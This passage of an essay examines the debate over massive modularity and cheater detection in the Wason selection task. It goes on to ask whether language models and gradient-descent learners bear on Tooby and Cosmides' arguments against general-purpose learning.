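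Fodor also demanded evidence that logical form has no effect once content is held constant. Cosmides and Tooby say their theory doesn't require this, since a mind can have both specialised and general rules of inference. They accept that people readily infer Q from P and "if P then Q", whatever the subject. They also question Fodor's distinction between form and content. They argue that for a mechanism that deals with exchange, "benefit to this person" is part of the form of a rule, much as "if" is in ordinary logic. If cassava root were poisonous, the elders' law would have the same grammar but would no longer be a social contract, because the root would no longer be a benefit.

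### Cheaters and honest mistakes

The 2010 experiments include a harder test for Fodor and Buller, because participants read the same social contract and only the story around it changed. Under the rule, students who go to Dover High School must live in Dover City, where residents pay high taxes to keep the school good. Participants imagined supervising four volunteers who assign students to schools, and had to decide which students' documents to check for violations.

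In one version, the volunteers were mothers who had processed their own children's documents and might have cheated. In another, they were angry with the supervisor for firing their best friend and wanted to cause chaos. In a third, they were helpful but absent-minded elderly ladies who might have made mistakes. In the version with the mothers, 68% of participants chose the right cards, compared with 45% for the saboteurs and 27% for the elderly ladies.

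A larger experiment, with about 350 participants, separated the possible reasons for this. Each participant read one of eight versions of the story, which varied in whether the volunteers intended to break a similar rule, whether they could benefit by breaking it, and whether they could easily do so. In some versions, code numbers hid the students' identities, which made cheating difficult. When intention, benefit and opportunity were all present, 64% of participants answered correctly. This fell to 46% with any two of them and 26% with one or none, about as low as for an ordinary indicative rule.

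No theory based only on the form of the rule can explain these differences. People's attention to harmful violations isn't a sufficient explanation either, because a child who gets into the wrong school by accident costs taxpayers as much as one who gets in by cheating. Cosmides and colleagues conclude that the mechanism specifically detects people who are disposed to cheat. They support this with earlier work by the psychologist Laurence Fiddick, who found that people notice accidental violations of safety rules as readily as deliberate ones.

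However, a general reasoner who knew enough about people might behave the same way. Someone with ordinary knowledge knows that a worker who forgets a gas mask is in as much danger as one who refuses to wear it, and that a forgetful volunteer is not dishonest. Such a reasoner would fit Samuels's Library Model. The experiments show that people's choices depend on the features that social contract theory picks out, but they are weaker evidence about whether a separate mechanism makes those choices.

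### Does the task measure reasoning at all?

Sperber and the psychologist Vittorio Girotto object to the task itself in *Does the selection task detect cheater detection?* (2002). They argue that people choose cards by an intuition about what is relevant, which they form simply by understanding the story. Many never reason about the rule. Experimenters can therefore get good or bad results on almost any rule by changing what the story makes relevant.

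In one of their examples, a prince boasts that his country has no serious economic problems and that everyone of working age has a job. People took this as a denial that there was any unemployment, so they looked for the unemployed, and 70% chose the right cards. When the prince said instead that people over 65 have no job, only 25% chose the right cards. Both claims are indicative, and neither is a social contract.

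Girotto and others produced the opposite effect with a deontic rule. Participants checked whether a travel agency's clients had obeyed a rule that travellers to East Africa must be immunised against cholera. With the rule in force, 62% chose P and not-Q. When told that the rule no longer applied, only 15% did, and 71% chose P and Q, the cards for clients who might have had an unnecessary injection. Social contract theory can explain why people stopped looking for violators, since ignoring an abolished rule isn't cheating, but it doesn't explain why so many of them looked for the same alternative.

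Fiddick, Cosmides and Tooby had defended the task in 2000 with a principle they called pre-emptive specificity. They argued that when a specialised mechanism and a more general one both respond to a problem, the specialised one should take over because it has better information about such problems. They also showed that people could find cheaters when the story contained no "if" sentence. In that story, a farmer and some villagers only told one another that they wanted corn or potatoes, and most participants still picked out the villagers who might have cheated.

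Sperber and Girotto (2002), in *Use or misuse of the selection task?*, answered that cheater detection can't take over from comprehension, because people have to understand a story before they can tell that it involves an exchange. They also pointed out that participants in the farmer experiment were asked directly who had cheated, which turned the puzzle into simply sorting cases into a category. When they asked people to find possible cheaters, gliders (aircraft without engines) and non-Italian foods, the success rates were 68%, 73% and 91% respectively, so cheaters were, if anything, the hardest to find.

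This is a serious problem for experiments that ask about cheating, including part of Cosmides's original work. It applies less directly to the 2010 experiments, which asked participants to look for broken rules, although the story about the mothers did raise the worry that some had cheated. Cosmides and colleagues argue that relevance can't explain those results either. A violation should be most relevant when mothers are trying to cheat despite the code numbers, since it would show that the safeguard had failed, yet participants did worse there than when cheating was easy. Sperber and Girotto could reply that the code numbers made cheating seem unlikely and therefore not worth checking. Their theory can accommodate either result, which is a weakness but also makes it hard to rule out.

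Their objection gives little comfort to Fodor or Buller, because Sperber and Girotto think that comprehension is itself the work of an evolved module.

### Evidence from the brain

Valerie Stone, Cosmides, Tooby and colleagues (2002) studied a patient with damage on both sides of the brain to the limbic system, a group of structures involved in emotion and memory. The patient was impaired at detecting violations of social contracts but could still detect violations of precautionary rules. On Fodor's account, the two kinds of rule have the same logical form, so damage to a general system for deontic reasoning should affect both. Brain-imaging studies of healthy people have also found different patterns of activity for the two kinds of rule.

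This is better evidence for separate systems than another difference in card choices would be, but it comes from one patient. Damage to a single system could also impair one task and spare the other if the first were more demanding. A second patient with the opposite pattern would make that explanation much less likely. In one of the imaging studies, Ermer and others found that reasoning about social exchange engages brain areas that people use to think about other minds, while reasoning about precautions does not. So the patient may have had difficulty with other people's intentions in general rather than with exchange in particular.

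Even a clear separation in an adult brain would not show that evolution had produced it. Brain damage can take away people's ability to read while leaving their speech intact, and Tooby and Cosmides themselves deny that there is an evolved module for reading.

### Evolved or learned?

Cosmides and colleagues point out that children can detect cheaters by the age of three or four, and that the Shiwiar, who hunt and garden in the Ecuadorian Amazon, show the same pattern of card choices as people in industrial societies. We would expect both findings if the ability were an evolved mechanism, but everyone could also learn it early, since people in every known society exchange favours and a three-year-old has already had plenty of disputes about turns and treats.

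They argue that learning would produce a different skill, because a lifetime of not getting what you are owed should make you good at spotting every broken contract, including those broken by accident. This assumes that people learn only from their losses. They might also learn that someone who cheated them once is likely to do so again, while someone who made an honest mistake is not. Buller thinks that experience shapes most of the brain's specialised circuits, so he could accept a cheater-detection system that developed in this way.

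Massive modularity proposes "hundreds or thousands" of specialised systems, so it would need much more support even if the cheater-detection mechanism turned out to be innate. Cosmides and Tooby say that researchers have so far identified only two classes of deontic rule on which people do well, social contracts and precautions, which would account for only two such systems.

Mechanisms for detecting cheaters would not be Fodorian modules, either, because you have to consider what a volunteer wants, what she knows and whether code numbers would stop her to decide whether she might be cheating. The story in these experiments gives participants much of the necessary information, so the Wason task does not test how people recognise an exchange in the first place, which is Fodor's input problem.

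## Can a general-purpose learner work?

Buller also argued that the brain handles its many different problems by one general method, forming specialised circuits as experience demands them. He first made this case in *Evolutionary Psychology, Meet Developmental Neurobiology* (2000), written with the philosopher Valerie Hardcastle. They accept that an adult brain is partly modular, but deny that natural selection designed the modules. In their view, selection produced the brain's capacity to reorganise itself, called plasticity, which in turn produces the modules.

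They compare the brain with the immune system. B cells, a type of white blood cell, use a single process to assemble antibodies against whatever enters the body. An adult ends up with a vast range of antibodies, each specialised for one target, without a separate gene for each. Someone reasoning as Tooby and Cosmides do might instead expect a separate evolved defence against each germ, because germs differ so much.

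Barrett and Kurzban use the same example in *Modularity in Cognition* to defend modules. They point out that each immune cell responds only to its own target, and that the system evolved to produce new responses to new germs. Both descriptions are accurate, because the process is general across germs but highly specialised for fighting germs as opposed to, say, digesting food.

### How circuits form

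The developing brain makes many more connections than it keeps. In an embryo, several motor neurons connect to each muscle fibre, and they appear to compete until only the most active one remains. Sensory input affects similar competition elsewhere. If one eye stays closed while the visual system is losing its surplus connections, that eye becomes functionally blind. Its retina still works, but the cortex no longer responds to it properly. Buller and Hardcastle conclude that genes produce the initial excess of connections and that activity then prunes it into circuits.

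Adult brains change too. When experimenters cut the median nerve of the hand in adult monkeys, the area of cortex that had responded to that nerve almost immediately began responding to other nerves in the hand. Buller and Hardcastle think that weak connections from those nerves must already have existed. They call brain areas "domain dominant", meaning that each handles mostly one kind of information but also handles some other kinds.

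The change in the monkeys' cortex is evidence against sealed-off modules, but Tooby and Cosmides did not require modules to be sealed off. It is weaker evidence against functional specialisation, because the cortex switched from one part of the hand to another and still processed touch, and nobody had shown that it could take over a task such as choosing a mate.

Buller and Hardcastle's main argument is that if experience forms the brain's specialised circuits, selection can't have shaped them, because selection can shape a trait only if genetic differences affect who has it. In *Adapting Minds*, Buller therefore described our main cognitive adaptation as "the process that continually generates and modifies these specialised brain circuits".

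In the symposium *Life After Evolutionary Psychology* (2007), he explained why this matters. If the circuits are adaptations to ancestral life, psychologists can identify them by asking which problems our ancestors faced, but if the circuits form differently in different surroundings, psychologists have to study how they develop.

### Replies about genes and development

Buller and Hardcastle also argued that there were too few genes to specify so many modules, but this argument fails. They estimated that at most about 40,000 genes were involved in building the brain, which has trillions of connections, and noted that people have roughly as many genes as mice. Plaisance, Reydon and Elgin reply in *Why the (gene) counting argument fails in the massive modularity debate* (2012) that the number of genes has no special bearing on the number of traits, because one gene can affect many structures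 and genes work in combination. Barrett and Kurzban point out that arms and legs depend largely on the same genes. If every feature of the body needed its own genes, there probably wouldn't be enough to build a single cell.

The argument from inheritance is harder to answer, but it seems to rely on too strict a standard for what counts as an adaptation. Barrett and Kurzban say that a module has to develop reliably in a normal environment, even if that environment supplies much of the information. The philosopher Catherine Driscoll similarly argues that Buller and Hardcastle's evidence often shows either that the environment plays a smaller role than they claim or that development depends on input that hardly changes between generations. She notes that a trait can then remain highly heritable. A circuit for recognising faces may need exposure to faces to form, but almost every infant sees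 faces, so selection could favour genes that help the circuit develop from that exposure.

Some of the activity that shapes the brain starts within the nervous system rather than in the outside world. Buller and Hardcastle themselves report that blocking the spontaneous firing of cells in the retina prevents a brain region that relays visual signals from forming its normal layers. Genes could influence that firing.

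Buller accepts that infants have a few innate learning biases, such as a tendency to look at three high-contrast blobs arranged like two eyes and a mouth. He notes that infants show no preference for real faces over the blobs, and concludes that full face recognition develops gradually from this minimal start. Barrett and Kurzban reply that a crude template for finding faces is still specialised for faces, because almost anything that fits it in natural surroundings is a face. The two sides agree on most of the facts but disagree about whether such a small bias counts as a module.

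The psychologist Gary Marcus objected in the 2007 symposium that a brain can be good at both rewiring itself and wiring itself in advance. Buller answered that he accepted innate equipment and specialised adult circuits, and denied only that the circuits were adaptations. Machery and Barrett, in *Debunking Adapting Minds* (2006), had thought this position ruled out too much. If selection didn't shape information-processing mechanisms in the cortex, then people have no evolved tendency to imitate prestigious individuals, yet many researchers outside Tooby and Cosmides' school believe that they do.

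Barrett and Kurzban also allow that practice might produce new modules, with a system for recognising objects giving rise to a separate one for reading. That is close to Buller's position. The remaining disagreement is about how many evolved starting points there are and how much each contains, and evidence of brain plasticity alone can't settle it.

### The iron law of intelligence

Tooby (2015) applied his view to machines in a short essay, *The Iron Law Of Intelligence*. The law is that "a program that makes you intelligent about one thing makes you stupid about ...". He inferred that there is "no master algorithm for general intelligence", and that intelligence would not appear just because computers had enough transistors or networked servers. He thought intelligence grows by adding different specialised programs, which he called "idiot savants". An engineer would have to work out when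 each program should run and how the programs could exchange information.

Large language models are hard to reconcile with Tooby's view of general-purpose learning. They are neural networks that learn mainly by predicting text, and engineers have improved them largely by giving similar designs more data and computing power. By late 2026 the same models could write software and prove new theorems. Tooby was wrong about how far one learning method could go with more computing power.

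The computer scientist Blaise Agüera y Arcas argues in *Evolutionary Transition* that such models were already general when people began to use them interactively, because a user can describe a new task and the model can attempt it, even if badly, without anyone having built a program for that task.

Some evidence still supports bundles of specialists. In robotics experiments by Anthropic, language models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller already trained for movement. This arrangement resembles the one Tooby proposed, although the controller also gets its skill from training.

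### The three arguments and a trained network

Tooby and Cosmides argued that a general learner would face too many options, would lack a single standard of success, and could not discover anything that the evidence from one lifetime doesn't reveal. We can test each argument on a real learner, a neural network.

A network contains many adjustable numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. During training, a computer measures the network's error, L, and calculates how a tiny change in each weight would affect it. It then changes all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error:

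w ← w − η∇L(w)

Here w stands for the weights, ∇L(w) for the slope of the error with respect to each of them, and η for the size of the step. This method is called gradient descent. A network with only a thousand weights, each with ten possible settings, would have 10¹⁰⁰⁰ configurations. Gradient descent starts from one of them and repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the error, rather than going through every configuration, so the number it doesn't visit hardly matters.

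The argument from combinatorial explosion applies to a learner that must examine its options one by one, but not to every general learner. A trained network doesn't enumerate every possible plan, because training has made some continuations much more likely than others.

Tooby and Cosmides could reply that gradient descent works only because the network has a suitable inductive bias, meaning whatever makes it favour some generalisations before it has seen the data. Salatiello (2026) makes a similar point in *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence*, using the No Free Lunch theorem. Suppose four objects each have a hidden label, 0 or 1, and you have seen three of the labels. If every assignment of labels is equally likely, the fourth is as likely to be 0 as 1, so no learner can predict it better than chance. Salatiello concludes that good biases must suit particular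 problems, and that engineers should build specialised modules.

The theorem shows that a learner needs some bias, but it averages over all possible worlds, most of which contain no useful pattern. A learner in our world might do well with a broad bias, such as a preference for simple regularities. Engineers use much the same kind of network, the transformer, for text, images and sound, which suggests that the bias can be quite broad. Tooby observed that evolution never had to solve every hypothetically possible problem, and engineers don't have to either.

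A single standard of success has also turned out to be less of an obstacle than Tooby and Cosmides expected. In the first and longest stage of its training, a language model has one objective, which is to give a high probability to the next word in a text. Its error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave the correct word, so raising that probability from 0.5 to 0.9 reduces the error from about 0.69 to about 0.11. Predicting a recipe requires some knowledge of cooking and predicting a proof requires some mathematics, so learning either one helps the model meet the same objective.

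Buller had made the same point about people. Cosmides and Tooby joked that a woman who used her criteria for food to choose a mate would end up with a very strange one. Buller replied that they had confused a solution with the mechanism that finds it. A girl who learns by imitation might see her parents choose plump, juicy peaches and do the same. When she later wants a mate, she would imitate how other women choose men, so the same method of learning would give her different criteria for mates than for food.

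But like Fodor's appeal to true belief, this leaves out whatever makes her want a mate. Similarly, a language model can predict what a sister would say about helping her brother without caring whether anyone helps him.

The third argument, from clueless environments, holds up best. A language model can learn that some foods are dangerous in pregnancy because doctors have recorded the outcomes of many thousands of pregnancies. An ancestral woman had no such records, so the model's success doesn't show that she could have learned the same thing from her own few pregnancies.

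### What people put into the machine

Language models learn from text written mostly by people, whose minds had already sorted the world into agents, promises, debts and lies, rather than from raw experience. Agüera y Arcas calls trained models compressed distillations of humanity's collective intelligence. If those minds contain evolved modules, a model could learn from what the modules produced without having any of its own. That would explain how a general learner can succeed now, but it wouldn't show that one could have succeeded on the savannah.

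But children also learn from other people, and modern children get many of their ideas from books. The defence works best for abilities that must have existed before anyone could teach them.

Large language models also learn from far more language than children do. According to Salatiello, they train on tens of trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A fast reader would need between 5,000 and 50,000 years to read them all. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt et al., 2023) says that children can acquire language from fewer than 100 million words. Even ten trillion tokens would be 100,000 for every word such a child had heard. A creature that needed this much experience to act sensibly would not have lived long enough to use it.

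The gap suggests that people start with much better inductive biases than language models, or get much better data, but it doesn't show that the biases are specific to particular subjects. Children see and touch the things they hear about, and they can ask questions. The BabyLM competition, which limited entrants to roughly the amount of language a child hears, produced networks that beat some models trained on trillions of words. Those networks had no built-in grammar, so some of the gap comes from inefficient training.

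Motivation is a separate problem. In 2015 Tooby wrote that AI systems had at most trivial motives and could take only a narrow range of actions. The claim about actions is out of date, because language models now act as agents on long tasks. But people still set the models' objectives by choosing what to reward in training and what to ask for afterwards. Evolution had to supply a human infant's objectives. Hunger, pain, disgust and affection for relatives may all need specialised machinery, even if one general learner then works out how to act on them.

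### Specialised parts that nobody designed

Networks often develop specialised parts during training. In *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, Dobs and colleagues (2022) trained networks to recognise faces, objects or both. The networks trained on both tasks developed largely distinct systems for them, although the researchers had not programmed them to keep the tasks apart. Salatiello cites similar results for networks trained on many cognitive tasks.

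This supports Buller, because it shows that an adult mind could contain a specialised system for faces without having inherited a design for one. But Dobs and colleagues also found that networks trained only on objects were poor at recognising faces, and networks trained only on faces were poor at recognising objects. That fits Tooby and Cosmides' principle that different problems call for different machinery. The experiment therefore somewhat strengthens the case for specialisation, while undermining the inference that a specialised system must be innate.

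Selection can also produce modularity. Salatiello describes simulations in which evolving networks became modular when their goals kept changing but shared the same sub-goals, or when connections were penalised. So specialisation can come from learning or evolution, and we can't tell which produced it just from finding it in a mature brain. Clark Barrett came to a compatible view. According to Cognition and Culture's *'The Shape of Thought' Book Club*, he denies that the distinctions between modular and non-modular, innate and learned, and evolved and not evolved all coincide.

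The philosopher Cameron Buckner, in *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines* (2023), uses neural networks to defend a moderate empiricism. He allows the mind innate faculties such as memory, attention and imagination, provided they aren't tied to particular subjects. Stephen Laurence and Eric Margolis defend the opposing view in *The Building Blocks of Thought* (2024). In their view, everyone accepts that people have some unlearned equipment, and the dispute is about what kind. They think much of it is specific to particular subjects. Their evidence includes the abilities of infants and of animals with little relevant experience. If a network learns an ability, that weakens arguments that the ability must be innate, but it doesn't show how infants or animals actually come to have it.

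### Language models and the four cards

The Wason task offers a more direct comparison. In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning*, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) gave language models versions of the task. Like people, the models did better with realistic rules, such as one requiring skydiving clients to have a parachute, than with arbitrary ones.

These models had no evolutionary history of exchanging favours, and nobody had given them a mechanism for detecting cheaters. A difference in performance between realistic and arbitrary rules is therefore not enough to show that such a mechanism is innate. A learner could pick up the pattern from text, which contains many sensible rules and many stories about people breaking them.

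The result doesn't explain away Cosmides' later experiments. A rule about parachutes is a precaution, not a social contract, and comparing realistic with arbitrary rules can't separate the effect of cheating from that of familiarity. A closer test would give models the story about school assignments and vary only whether the volunteers intended to cheat, stood to benefit and had the opportunity. If the models' accuracy fell as people's did when any of these was missing, learning from text would be enough to produce the pattern that Cosmides and colleagues attribute to a specialised mechanism. A defender of the mechanism could still say that the people who wrote the text had it. If a model solved every version, it would be better at logic than most undergraduates, and its results would be little evidence of how they reason.
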